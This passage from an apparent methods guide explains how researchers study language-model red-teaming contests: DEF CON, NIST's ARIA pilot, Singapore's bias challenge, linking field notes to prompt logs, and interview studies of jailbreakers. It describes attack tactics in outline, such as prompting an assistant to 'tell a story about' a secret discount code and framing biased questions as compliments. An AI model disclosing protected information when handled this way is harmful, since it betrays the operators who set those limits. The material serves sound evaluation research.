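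The organisers conclude that the models didn't "further radicalize users" who gave them aggressive content, and in most cases matched the harmfulness of the query. Coders can compare the tone of a reply with that of a prompt, but they can't tell from the log whether users were radicalized, because it doesn't record anyone's opinions. The aggressive prompts also came from contestants who were trying to score points.

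The outputs have no vendor labels, so this data can't be used to compare developers. The systems also weren't equivalent, since some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied products with extra layers of filtering. The overall rate of 15.5% is therefore an average over quite different systems. Employees of Cohere and Google, which both had models in the contest, helped write the report, and the organisers sent it to all their partners for review before publication. They say the analysis was independent.

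The grading must also have been hurried. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that there were seven judges, which would mean each graded more than 900 submissions. A study using this data should have its own coders re-label a sample before relying on the grades.

### The ARIA pilot and its sequel

Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot of NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot's procedure in a report for NIST (2025). The red-teaming part took place online in September and October 2024, and any adult living in the United States could enrol. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers counted 457 people, while a participant's blog post, *Red Teaming 2*, gives more than 500. Some people may have enrolled without taking part, so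 neither number is a safe denominator for calculating rates.

Participants tried to make applications reveal television spoilers, suggest unsuitable food or give false travel information. These harmless tasks stood in for serious risks. A spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information that an application should withhold. Anyone applying the results to real secrets needs to argue that the models handle spoilers and secrets in the same way.

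Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues (NIST's word for conversations) from the red-teaming and two other kinds of test. Four of them produced 964 risk assessments, about 1.9 per dialogue. They judged that the application had violated a guardrail in 185 assessments and that it hadn't in 445, and said they couldn't tell in 111. In the other 223, they made no decision about a violation because of their answer to an earlier question.

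Violations therefore make up 29.4% of the clear answers, 25.0% if "can't tell" counts as an answer, or 19.2% of all the assessments. NIST also lists 267 "calibrated" decisions, 49 yes and 218 no, for a violation rate of 18.4%. NIST's *ARIA Annotation* describes a step for feedback and calibration after annotators apply the scheme, so these decisions presumably reflect some discussion. None of them is "can't tell", perhaps because calibration resolved the doubts or because the annotators had to choose yes or no.

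The pilot also showed that human attackers do not always find more risk than a fixed list of prompts. NIST combined labels and questionnaires into a risk score from 0 to 10. One meal-planning application scored 6.30 on a fixed list but only 3.39 when people tried to break it. The list included requests for July 4th hamburgers that mentioned a nut allergy, coeliac disease and "the more raw, the better", so its eight prompts may have been well chosen. A travel application showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.72 on the fixed list and 2.88 under red-teaming.

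The 30 highest scorers from the online round were eligible for an in-person follow-up in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in security. Participants worked in two teams on systems from four developers, including one that generated video. Kennedy and colleagues say that participants also had to judge whether a NIST list of risk categories was useful for red-teaming, in effect criticising the codebook they were using. Any success rate from this event would describe what selected attackers can do in teams, and it wouldn't be comparable with the online round.

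### Nine countries in Singapore

In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran a contest on cultural bias in nine Asian countries. The table shows the counts from IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) and the rates calculated from them.

| | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Submissions | 2,209 | 3,104 |
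| Accepted | 1,335 | 1,887 |
| Accepted per submission | 60.4% | 60.8% |
| Accepted per participant | 24.7 | 6.1 |

The success rates per submission are almost identical, but the in-person participants had four times as many successes each as the online participants. They were specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology who had attended workshops and had a half-day session for the task. The online participants could log in at any time over 12 days, and some may have done so only once. IMDA gives the in-person average as about 30 per person, which would fit roughly 45 active participants instead of 54.

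Some of the report's percentages are shares of successes, which readers can mistake for success rates. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of accepted submissions and English for 30.6%. IMDA takes this to indicate that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills influenced the result. Comparing the safeguards requires the number of attempts in each language, because if participants also made 69.4% of their attempts in regional languages, the safeguards performed equally well in both.

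86.1% of the successes needed only one prompt. The organisers had designed the scoring to reward single prompts because these are easier to turn into automated tests. The figure supports IMDA's claim that bias is easy to elicit, but it can't show how often bias would emerge in a longer conversation.

The organisers told participants to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. This gave coders a better basis for labelling apparent aims than they had at DEF CON. One successful strategy was to phrase a biased question as a compliment, such as asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people.

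The labelling was unusually careful. Experts from each country helped define which stereotypes mattered there, and trained annotators worked from a written guide with rules for borderline cases. IMDA recommends consulting local people so that the threshold for harm fits each country's expectations. This makes the labels more meaningful but makes rates harder to compare between countries, because "harmful" may not mean the same thing in each. Each country also tested only three of the four models, and not always the same three.

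IMDA used automated topic grouping and sentiment analysis only for the English data. People read the regional-language outputs and asked participants for feedback. Most of the successes therefore depended on slower human analysis, which IMDA calls very resource-intensive and hopes to automate.

### The standard of proof at DEF CON in 2024

At DEF CON in 2023, a participant needed only one bad output to score. The following year, according to CSET, the organisers required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* says that single examples can show a tester where to look but aren't a proper evaluation of a model.

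Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose a model gives a bad answer to 5% of prompts of a certain kind. Someone who tries 40 of them has an 87% chance of getting at least one bad answer, and can then submit only that one, whereas a complete log would also include the other 39 prompts.

A tester can get stronger evidence by choosing a kind of request, writing 20 new versions of it and reporting every result. If 12 fail, the estimated failure rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. One failure in one trial would give an interval from 2.5% to 100%. The failure that gave the tester the idea shouldn't count among the 20, because the tester selected it for being a failure. Running one prompt 20 times measures only how reliably that wording works.

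The adjudicators also needed a standard to compare the outputs with. They defined a flaw as behaviour outside the model's documented purpose, and judged each report on whether it was important, well supported and inconsistent with the documentation. One participant with a background in policy research noticed that the documentation could be read as endorsing legal advice, and got OLMo to give some that was partly incorrect and invented. The organisers then amended the documentation to exclude this use. The next day, the same output would no longer have contradicted the documentation, although the model hadn't changed.

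Most participants were used to computer security, where one working attack is enough, and the requirement to show a systematic flaw frustrated some of them. During the first day, the adjudicators introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts and kept $500 for systematic flaws. At the end of the day, they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past safeguards by disguising what the user wants, because they had received so many. One security engineer complained about both the original requirement and the later restriction, but he went on to win two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus. He also won seven $50 bounties, for a total of $2,350, and the adjudicators believe he would have given up without these smaller payments.

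The acceptance rules changed during this contest, so a comparison of acceptance on the two days would reflect that change as much as the participants or the model. The codebook therefore needs to record the date of each decision and the rule in force at the time. The higher standard also took a lot of work to apply, because the adjudicators treated each of the 200 reports as a small scientific paper. Spot checks revealed several reports whose arguments didn't match their own data.

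## Joining the field notes to the prompt log

A team that has typed up its notes and coded its log has two accounts of the same event, which at first don't match. The notes might place a woman at seat 41 at 14:20, while the log has an account number and a conversation that began at 21:22. Unless the team can show that both entries concern the same person at the same moment, it will probably publish a success rate in one chapter and some anecdotes in another. O'Cathain, Murphy and Nicholl (2010) report in *Three techniques for integrating data in mixed methods studies* that health researchers who collect both numbers and interviews often fail to combine them, and so learn no more than they would from two separate studies.

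### Linking the records

The first step is to match the times in the notes and the log. Many systems store times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Las Vegas is seven hours behind UTC in August, so the log would show a prompt from 14:22 as 21:22 and give anything typed after 17:00 the next day's date. The observer's watch adds a smaller error. If the observer wrote down the watch time and the platform time together, the team can calculate the difference and correct every note. A second pair of readings from the evening will show whether the watch gained or lost time during the day. The team can then check the correction against an event that affected everyone. The network failed at noon on the first day of the 2023 contest, so prompts from every account should have stopped at once. If the corrected notes put the failure at 12:04, the correction is probably wrong.

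The team also needs a key that connects seats to accounts. About 14 people used each seat in 2023, so the key has one row per session, meaning one person's turn at one seat. Each row gives the seat, start time, finish time and account. Someone who changes seats gets two rows. The team flags any session in which two people shared a keyboard, because the log lists everything they typed under one person's account.

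Briefings, network failures, rule changes and hints can affect many people at once, so they belong in a separate timeline. For each event, the timeline gives the start, the end, the tables it reached and the observer who recorded it. The team can add a column to the log that marks each conversation as before the event, after it, or unknown if nobody was watching that table. If the nearest observer was at table 2, the lack of a note about a hint at table 9 isn't evidence that table 9 didn't get one.

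Before matching notes with individual conversations, the team should find out what makes the software start a new one. In *The Hermeneutics of Trace Data*, Crowston, Osterlund and Jackson argue that traces are products of particular systems and practices, and that researchers should not treat them as ready-made data. For example, if a platform opens a new conversation after every submission, an observer may see one continuous attempt that the log records as three conversations. Repeated entries cause a similar problem. *Feeling Wistful* (2026), a study of how people explore research papers, merged repeated and half-typed searches before analysing them. The team should also count a prompt as one if someone sent it three times while the software was slow.

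Someone then looks for a conversation that fits each note by session, time (to within about a minute) and subject. The match is certain if all three fit and probable if only two do. They shouldn't see the grades while matching, because it is tempting to attach an exciting note to a successful conversation. The notes also need enough detail to search for, so an entry that reads only "see log" can't be matched. *Teaching and Learning Ethnography for Software Engineering Contexts* (2024) warns that researchers tend to lose concentration when they know that something else is capturing the data.

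The table shows the result for the invented scene at table 6, where a model recommended honey for a baby's cough. The observer's watch is assumed to have been two minutes behind the platform's clock.

| Watch | Platform | Field notes | Prompt log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | 14:22 | The woman at seat 41 reads the advice about honey and says "boring" | First conversation: question and answer. A second conversation opens |
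| 14:24 | 14:26 | Her neighbour tells her that babies can't have honey | No new message |
| 14:26 | 14:28 | A facilitator suggests a test for what counts as harm | No new message |
| 14:27 | 14:29 | She goes back to the first conversation | She submits the first conversation |

A reader with only the last column would see a seven-minute pause and a change of mind.

Some entries won't match, and the team should list them with a reason for each. A note may describe a prompt that the participant deleted before sending, or one that the network lost. Many more conversations will have no note, because nobody was watching or because the participant refused permission. It is better to leave a doubtful match blank than to settle it from memory a month later. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026), which analysed a long record of its author's own work with AI, abandoned every coding decision that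 the visible text couldn't settle. It therefore dropped one variable altogether, even though the author had been there and might have remembered the answer.

The team should also compare the success rate of the matched conversations with the rate for the whole log. If observers saw successes in 40% of the conversations they watched and the overall rate is 15%, the observers spent too long at the lively tables, or people worked differently when someone was watching.

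### Twelve tables and one hint

In an invented event, people at twelve tables try to make a hotel's booking assistant reveal a discount code that it is supposed to keep secret. Each table produces ten conversations in one turn. At each of three tables, 7 of the 10 conversations succeed. At each of six others, 2 succeed, and at each of the last three, 1 does. That makes 21 + 12 + 3 = 36 successes in 120 conversations, or 30%.

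One observer followed the only facilitator throughout the turn. According to the notes, he stopped at tables 1, 2 and 3 between 10:12 and 10:15 and said, "Get it to tell you a story about the code." These are the three tables with 7 successes. The other nine tables succeeded in 15 of 90 conversations, or 17%.

The hint affects how precisely the overall rate can be estimated. The usual formula for a 95% margin, 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 120), gives about 8 percentage points either way. It assumes the 120 conversations are independent, but people at the same table hear the same advice and copy one another. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the outcomes at the same table are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different tables, and 1 if all ten conversations at each table end the same way.

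To estimate it, the analyst scores each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and compares the variation between tables with the variation within them. For the variation between tables, the analyst squares the difference between each table's rate and 0.30, multiplies by ten conversations and adds up the results. The total is 6.6, and dividing by 11 (one less than the number of tables) gives 0.60. The variation within tables adds up to 18.6. Dividing that by 108 (120 conversations minus 12 tables) gives 0.172. Then:

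intraclass correlation = (0.60 − 0.172) / (0.60 + 9 × 0.172) ≈ 0.20

The design effect shows how much information the clustering costs:

design effect = 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.20 = 2.8

The 120 conversations therefore give about as much information as 120 / 2.8 ≈ 43 independent ones. The margin of error grows from 8 points to about 14, which widens the range from 22%–38% to 16%–44%. Even this range is slightly too narrow, because the margin is nearly 16 points once the calculation accounts for there being only twelve tables.

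Adding tables would help more than adding conversations from the same tables. With the same correlation, three conversations from each of forty tables would also total 120 conversations, but the design effect would be 1.4 and the effective sample size about 86.

Without tables 1 to 3, the clustering disappears. The other nine tables differ less than they usually would by chance alone, though real tables would rarely be this similar. Whatever set the first three apart accounts for all the clustering in this example, and the hint is an obvious candidate.

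The hint is still only a candidate explanation. There are 220 ways to choose three tables out of twelve, so a facilitator who chose at random and gave a useless hint would have picked the three best tables one time in 220. But facilitators don't choose at random, and he may have stopped where people asked good questions or were already close to the answer. The calculation is also worthless if the team first saw which tables did well and then searched the notes for something those tables had in common, because any three tables will have something in common.

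The timeline allows a better test. Suppose each of the three tables had finished three conversations when the facilitator arrived, and 21 of the 30 conversations in total succeeded. If 2 of the first 9 succeeded and 19 of the later 21 did, the hint looks important. If 6 of the first 9 succeeded and 15 of the later 21 did, the success rate rose only from 67% to 71%, and the explanation must be something that happened earlier.

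The team should publish both 30% and 17% and explain the difference. The 17% figure may better indicate what people manage without help. The 70% at the first three tables may be more relevant to a developer worried about attackers who have read a tutorial.

### Following a thread

Once the records are linked, researchers can use a technique that O'Cathain and colleagues call "following a thread" and credit to Moran-Ellis and colleagues. The researchers first analyse each source separately, then choose a question or theme from one and trace it through the other.

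Their example comes from a study by Adamson and colleagues of when people decide to see a doctor, which used 22 interviews and 911 survey responses. People in the interviews spoke of not using services unnecessarily, so the researchers expected views about proper use to explain who sought help. The survey didn't support this, because respondents who thought that people misused health services were as likely as anyone else to say they would go. The researchers went back to the interviews and noticed that when people talked about unnecessary use, they meant other patients' visits, not their own, and that they considered anxiety a good reason to go. The researchers then returned to the survey and found that anxiety about the symptoms did predict seeking help.

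*An Evaluation of the Implementation of Maternal Obesity Pathways of Care* used a more exhaustive version. Two researchers took each concept from the first of three studies and searched the other two for related material, then did the same for concepts that appeared only in the second or third. This makes it harder to pursue only the interesting threads, but it takes much longer.

At the invented event, an analyst starts with the facilitator's words and searches the log for requests for a story. They appear in 18 of the 30 conversations at tables 1 to 3 and in 9 of the 90 elsewhere. Six of those nine are at table 4, all after 10:15. The observer's map shows that people at table 4 sat close enough to table 3 to overhear. So the 17% doesn't come entirely from people who had no hint.

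At Table 4, only 2 of the 10 conversations succeeded although 6 used the story, which also makes the hint look less powerful. Perhaps people there caught only half of the advice, or the facilitator told the first three tables something else that the observer missed. Someone has to ask the facilitator what he said, preferably that afternoon.

### Trace ethnography

Searching a log for a phrase works only if the analyst knows what the phrase meant to the people who typed it. *Trace Ethnography* (Geiger and Ribes, 2011) gives a general introduction to a method that combines participant observation with logs to reconstruct what people do in systems spread over many places. Geiger and Ribes developed the method on Wikipedia, where most editors never meet, and first used the term in a 2010 paper on how editors there banned a vandal.

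In a retrospective article also titled *Trace Ethnography*, Geiger (2016) explains how the method began. As a master's student, he could tell what was going on from the record of changes to a Wikipedia page, but his adviser, Ribes, couldn't. Geiger knew, for instance, that an editor who adds the tag "db-a7" to an article has nominated it for speedy deletion, and that any administrator who agrees can then delete it without further discussion. Another editor may remove the tag, but the article's creator may not. He had learned this by having one of his own articles tagged and later by tagging other people's. He insists that researchers have to become part of a group before they can interpret its traces.

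The method's value is clearest in a dispute about software robots. An earlier study, *Even Good Bots Fight*, counted each time one Wikipedia bot undid another's edit as conflict, and reported a great deal of it. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the work with knowledge of how the bots operate. Their first example is Addbot, which removed links that a new central database had made redundant. In doing so, it undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days in March 2013. Its operator had applied for permission, explained the task in public and obtained approval from many Wikipedia communities. The earlier study's data ended in 2010 and so did not include Addbot, but its definition would have made this the most aggressive bot fight on record.

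Geiger and Halfaker then collected 924,945 cases, across seven languages, of one bot undoing another's edit. In articles, half of these reversals came more than 62 days after the original edit, a long delay if the bots were fighting. In English articles, the bot whose edit was undone didn't respond in 93.2% of cases.

These figures suggested that most cases weren't conflict, but the researchers couldn't find a general rule for identifying real conflicts from the records alone. They read cases until they recognised a type, wrote a pattern that found similar cases by their edit summaries, and checked a random sample of the matches for other kinds of case. They then repeated the process on the remaining cases. An analyst of a prompt log could work the same way, starting from a scene in the notes. A search for "story" will also find people who wanted a bedtime story for a laugh, and a sample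 of 30 results would show roughly how many.

Geiger thinks "ethnography" is probably the wrong word when software generates the traces automatically and people don't rely on them in their own work. This is true of most prompt logs. Participants at a contest seldom read one another's logs, but they do write submissions for graders, and at DEF CON in 2024 they exchanged messages with the adjudicators about their reports. By Geiger's standard, those records suit ethnography much better than the prompts do.

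The organisers' own documents may fit it too. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) examines a program that scores the aesthetic quality of images. After an audit of the program's biases, the researchers used digital documents from its development to investigate where those biases came from, because an audit can reveal a bias without explaining how it arose. Similarly, a success rate doesn't explain why one task was so much easier than another, but earlier drafts of the task sheet might.

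The comparison with Wikipedia is also limited, because Addbot's operator had to explain himself in a written discussion that is still available, while the facilitator at table 3 explained himself to nobody. At a live event, the field notes have to supply much of the information that Geiger and Halfaker got from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

### Agreement, silence and the joint display

A thread covers one question at a time. To compare all the main findings, O'Cathain and colleagues recommend a "triangulation protocol". The researchers finish analysing each source separately, then list the findings on one page. For each finding, they decide whether the sources agree, partly agree or conflict, or whether the finding is missing from one source. A conflict doesn't mean the study has failed.

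In one of their examples, a survey found that carers of heart patients at a new service were more likely than others to rate hospital visits as inconvenient. The interviews confirmed the complaint but showed that the inconvenience mattered little to carers compared with the patient's survival. Both findings were accurate, but the survey alone would have made the problem look worse than it was.

When something appears in only the field notes or only the prompt log, the reason needs some thought. Some gaps are expected, such as laughter missing from the log. But if 40 conversations in the log use a trick that the notes never mention, the observers probably weren't at the tables where people were using it.

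The third technique that O'Cathain and colleagues describe is a "mixed methods matrix". Each row is a case with both kinds of data, such as a table at a contest, and the columns hold the numbers and the observations. They used one to examine 21 health studies. Two rows showed that having experienced qualitative staff was neither necessary nor sufficient for a team to get its qualitative work published, although researchers had told them it was necessary. Sorting a matrix of the twelve invented tables by success would make table 4 stand out in the same way.

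A matrix is one form of joint display, which is any table or figure that brings the two kinds of results together to produce new insights. Fetters, Curry and Creswell (2013) discuss such displays in *Achieving Integration in Mixed Methods Designs*. *Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Results in Health Science Mixed Methods Research* (2015) examined 19 published examples and found that the most common types were statistics arranged by theme and side-by-side comparisons. *Navigating Integration in Mixed‐Methods*, a guide for new nursing researchers, recommends including an interpretation of the combined results. The display below includes one for the invented event.

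| Matter | Prompt log | Field notes | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Tables 1–3: 21 of 30 (70%). Tables 4–12: 15 of 90 (17%) | The facilitator gave a hint at tables 1–3 only | The hint is a candidate cause |
| Use of the hint | Requests for a story in 18 of 30 conversations at tables 1–3 and 9 of 90 elsewhere | He suggested a story about the code | Agreement: many people followed the advice |
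| Table 4 | 6 of 10 conversations ask for a story, and 2 of 10 succeed | People could overhear table 3 | Partial agreement: the advice spread, but success didn't |
| Experience | Silent | People at tables 1 and 2 arrived together, talking about earlier contests | A rival explanation for the high rate |
| Cheering at table 5 | No accepted submission until 10:44 | At 10:31 the table cheered and someone said, "It gave it up" | Conflict: read the conversation |

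The row on experience may be the most useful, although nothing in it comes from the log. An analyst looking only for agreement would have left it out. *Applying mixed methods to pilot feasibility studies to inform intervention trials* warns against that approach, and recommends joint displays for analysis as well as presentation. It makes sense to draw one while the team can still collect more evidence. A team that drew the display above on the last evening of an event would know to ask the people at tables 1 and 2 how many contests they had entered.

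Teams often forget to plan time for comparing the findings. Of the two people comparing them, one should know the field notes well and the other the prompt log, so that each can object when the other overstates a finding.

### When the notes and the log conflict

*Using quantitative and qualitative data in health services research* (Moffatt, White and colleagues, 2006) reports a much larger conflict between two sets of data. In a pilot trial, 126 people over 60 received advice on claiming welfare benefits. Questionnaires showed almost no effect on health or social life, but in interviews with 25 of the participants, those who had gained money described better food, easier travel and "peace of mind". The researchers finished analysing each set of data separately before comparing them, so neither result influenced the other.

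The researchers considered six responses to the conflicting results. They could accept that the methods answered different questions, check the quality of each, compare the two samples, collect more data, find out whether the advice had worked as intended, or ask whether the questionnaires measured what people talked about in the interviews. When they checked the quality of the trial, they found that about 14% of those entitled to money hadn't received any by the first follow-up, and that the others had received it for only two months on average. When they asked whether the advice had worked as intended, they found that 75 of the 126 participants had already received benefits before the study, which the researchers hadn't anticipated. The questionnaires also didn't measure maintaining independence, which was important to the people interviewed. Data collected at 24 months confirmed both original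 results, and the researchers reported them together without declaring either correct.

When the field notes and prompt log from an evaluation event disagree, it is best to check for recording errors first. The cheer at table 5 could have come from another seat, the clock correction could be wrong, or the network may have lost a conversation. If none of these applies, the analyst reads what was on the screen at 10:31. Suppose the model had made up a convincing discount code. The people at the table would have believed they had succeeded, but the grader would have rejected the submission because the code was false.

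The notes and the log are then both accurate, but they are based on different definitions of success. The grade should remain a rejection, but the team can add a label for participants who thought they had succeeded, then search the log for other made-up codes. If there are many, some participants went home wrongly thinking they had broken the assistant, and the model's false answers were protecting the real code.

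It helps to decide in advance which record to trust for what when the two conflict. *Feeling Wistful* used logs to establish what participants did, and participants' own accounts to interpret the experience and judgement behind it. That is a sensible starting point for a contest, where the log is better evidence of the words someone sent and when, and the notes are better evidence of who was at the keyboard and what anyone said aloud. Neither record settles what a participant intended, although a remark made at 10:31 is better evidence of that than an explanation given at the prize-giving.

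Some conflicts will remain. For each one, the team should publish both versions and the checks it made. If the conflict affects the success rate, the team should calculate the rate under each version.

### How a vivid scene biases the coding

An observer who saw table 5 cheer will remember it for months, and may read excitement into the log where there is none. With "it gave it up" in mind, an ordinary reply with an exclamation mark can look like triumph. Someone who knows about the hint at table 1 may likewise read any request for a story as obedience to the facilitator, although people have been asking models for stories for years.

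A few borderline cases can change the size of the gap. Suppose that 4 of the 21 successes at the first three tables are borderline because the model gave only part of the code, and that 4 of the failures elsewhere are borderline for the same reason. A coder who expects the hint to work may count the first four as successes and the other four as failures, which gives 70% against 17%, a gap of 53 points. A coder with the opposite expectation would get 17 of 30 against 19 of 90, or 57% against 21%, a gap of 36 points. If the codebook doesn't mention partial codes, neither coder has broken its rules.

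The simplest protection is to have people label the log before they read the notes, with the table numbers hidden. An observer can't do this, so at least one coder should be someone who wasn't at the event. Researchers can then compare the two sets of labels, using kappa or a count of disagreements. If the observer finds more successes than the other coder at tables 1 to 3 and nowhere else, the hint has probably affected the observer's judgement, although the comparison won't prove who is right.

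Some labels should change in light of the field notes. For example, a note may show that a logged question that looks like an attack was a joke for a neighbour. The team can keep the first label in one column, put the revised label in another and cite the note that justifies the change, so that anyone can count how often the notes changed a label. The note must be about that session, because a general impression that people at the event joked a lot is not enough to justify a change.

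It also helps to search for cases that contradict the scene. For each conversation at tables 1 to 3 in which the story worked, the analyst can look for one in which it failed and one that succeeded by another method. Twelve of the 30 conversations at those tables didn't ask for a story. Even if the other 18 all succeeded, at least 3 of the 21 successes must have used some other method, which nobody at the event wrote down.

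## What studies of red-teaming have found, and by which methods

Researchers have mostly used interviews to study how people red-team. Interviews are good for learning why people do the work and how they interpret it, but less good for learning what happens in a session, because people forget, tidy up their accounts and can't report what they didn't notice. One of the main studies combined interviews with observation at three events, but most of its findings come from the interviews.

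### Who the researchers spoke to and what they watched

Singh and colleagues first observed the DEF CON contest in August 2023. In January 2024 they observed the AI Democracy Projects' test of models' answers about elections, and the next month they observed an event in Greenwood, a district of Tulsa, Oklahoma. The Tulsa event was an exercise in "purple-teaming", in which people cooperate instead of playing attackers. Participants tried to break models, but they also explored ways of using them in areas of Black life.

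The researchers held the interviews over Zoom. They found people through their own professional networks and then asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling), without aiming for a representative sample. They offered a $25 gift card for each half-hour. In the first round of coding, each researcher picked some transcripts and labelled passages with whatever categories seemed to fit. The team discussed differences at weekly meetings and turned recurring patterns into a codebook. A different researcher then used the codebook to code each transcript again. Each member wrote a long memo on one question, such as who should take part in red-teaming, and the team merged the memos into the published text. They acknowledge that some of the memos overlapped.

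A second reader guards against one person's habits, though the researchers don't report how often the two readers agreed. They describe this procedure only for the transcripts, and don't explain how they wrote up or analysed what they saw at the events.

The dates of the interviews also limit what they can show. The researchers interviewed 25 of the 26 people in 2023, before the second and third events, and interviewed the other, a participant from Tulsa, later. Three people, including one of the DEF CON participants, were interviewed in the days before the DEF CON contest opened, so they could describe only what they expected. Six of the 26 are listed as event participants, five from DEF CON and one from Tulsa. Most of the others are specialists in AI safety, security, auditing or policy.

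Some of the researchers belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a nonprofit that was a community partner in the DEF CON contest, so they were partly studying an event their own organisation had helped to host. Will, a security practitioner whom they quote often, had helped the nonprofit with a grant application. The researchers say that the disputes they describe involve them too, since they share an interest in preventing harms such as stereotyping. These connections probably got them interviews that an outsider would have struggled to arrange, but may also have made it harder to find people who thought the exercise pointless.

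For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models on their own initiative. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees' jobs included distinguished engineer, penetration tester, artist, and stock-keeper at a cannabis farm. After the first interview, the researchers realised that concrete examples made the conversation much more productive, so they began asking interviewees to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing.

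The recordings came to 1,603 minutes, or about 57 minutes per person. Two researchers coded the first three interviews together and then invited one of those interviewees to join them as a third analyst, because they valued his knowledge. The three coded most of the next 12 interviews separately, and the first author coded the last 13 alone. The new analyst brought an insider's understanding, much as Geiger did for Wikipedia. He also helped decide what his peers had meant, and the researchers don't discuss how much his own views shaped the results.

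*Organization Matters* is based on interviews with 17 people in China, who were 26 years old on average. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. The researchers recruited them through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, and then by snowball sampling. They turned away two people who tested AI systems in textile factories, because a badly made textile doesn't harm the system's users. Their breakdown by employer adds up to 15 people: six at technology companies, five university researchers, two at independent red-teaming firms and two on government projects. The study examines how organisations shape red-teaming, but relatively few of its participants do this work inside a company that builds the models.

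Only two of the 17 were women. Inie and colleagues approached twelve practitioners who weren't men, and four agreed to talk. Having so few women is a particular weakness in research on harm. Peter, an auditor whom Singh and colleagues interviewed, pointed out that men and women have very different experiences on social media, and they could easily notice different things in a model's replies too.

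### What observation contributed

At DEF CON, Singh and colleagues talked to people in the queue, listened to the experts on stage and joined conversations in the hallways. They write that they repeatedly encountered the same uncertainty about what red-teaming includes and how to do it in a way that reduces harm. That uncertainty became the subject of their research. A team that had started with interviews about "red-teaming" might instead have assumed that everyone meant the same thing by it.

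The finished text has little other evidence of observation. It cites field notes three times, always for the same conversation with Will on 26 July 2023, about two weeks before the DEF CON contest. Two details from Tulsa probably come from attending the event. One participant asked a language model about the oral history of Oscarville, a Black neighbourhood in Georgia that disappeared under a reservoir, and the model couldn't answer. Another task was to use a model to plan the launch of a business, with finances, marketing and a product roadmap.

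The question about Oscarville exposed a gap that a list of standard harms probably wouldn't cover, and the business task shows that the event was partly a lesson in using the product. But Singh and colleagues don't describe what happened next at either table. They don't say whether the person who asked about Oscarville shrugged, complained or tried to teach the model the story, or whether anybody recorded the failure.

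The researchers conclude that clashes over methods and authority surfaced in "our interviews and fieldwork", but it is hard to separate what they observed from what they were told. Almost every clash they describe in detail comes from an interview. They may well have seen such arguments in person, but they don't show one taking place.

### Disagreement about what red-teaming is

The strongest finding from the interviews is that practitioners don't agree on what they are doing. Singh and colleagues describe their disputes as "boundary-work", the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for how scientists distinguish their profession from other activities. Some practitioners insist on the definition used in computer security, where a red team examines an organisation's people and procedures as well as its software. Others treat the definition as something to work out by trying different methods. One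 practitioner, Will, took both positions. He dismissed much current work as ordinary checking, but a few months later he told the researchers that red-teaming did exist and that its definition was still "being discovered".

Inie and colleagues have better evidence on this point than most because they held their interviews before settling on a name for the activity. When asked what they called it, six people said "prompt engineering" and four said "red teaming". Others suggested prompt injection, hacking, jailbreaking, scrying, spellcasting and fairness evaluation. One person replied with a picture of a skull-faced figure moving shapes on a wall without touching them. The researchers chose the term "red teaming" during the analysis.

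The study defines red-teaming by five characteristics: people look for a model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand, depend on one another's discoveries, and have an "alchemist mindset", meaning that they mix things together and see what happens. It also lists 12 strategies and 35 techniques.

Some of these characteristics follow from how the researchers chose people. They looked for those who shared jailbreaks openly, so the finding that the work is a team effort isn't surprising. They were interested in prompts written by people, so the finding that the work is manual reflects the study's scope as much as its evidence. They also acknowledge that nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. The search for limits and the alchemist mindset have firmer support, because both showed in how people spoke without being asked to define anything. The most common metaphor described the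 model as a fortress with walls to get around, and one man compared his method to hacking at something with a machete.

The researchers also learned from the interviews where prompts came from. One interviewee worried that they had given him too much credit for a blog post, and explained that he had mostly collected and analysed other people's examples. A prompt log would have listed each of those prompts under whoever typed it. Contest organisers who want to know how tricks spread could ask participants where they first saw them.

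People also disagree about what counts as a fault, which matters more than what they call the practice. Pravin, who works on responsible AI in industry, told Singh and colleagues that people are uncertain about what they want from models "to begin with". The researchers give the example of Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. The system was adding diversity terms to users' requests so that, for instance, pictures of chief executives wouldn't all show white men. In the debate that followed, some people thought models shouldn't repeat historical bias and others objected to any attempt to erase it, so a grader at a contest would have had to take a side.

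Written instructions can settle such questions in advance, but Pravin objected to this as well, arguing that a company erases a crowdworker's own values when it tells them which judgement to follow. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed people who make test prompts. These people shape what counts as harmful long before a test session begins, so an ethnographer who studied only the session would never meet them.

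Emily, an industry practitioner, preferred loose instructions because they might reveal harms that nobody had considered. Paras, who had joined red-teaming exercises at his company, liked having a list of harms because it told him where to start, but he had noticed that people fall back on the list even when organisers encourage them to look further. Researchers could test whether a list narrows the search by giving one to half the participants and using the log to count how many kinds of fault each group finds.

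### Attackers and ordinary users

Several interviewees doubted that red-teaming reveals much about normal use. Paras said that nobody knows how to red-team for ordinary users, because red-teamers behave like hostile ones. Sam, who also works in industry, disliked calling tests of content "red-teaming" because the term implies that a company's customers are its enemies.

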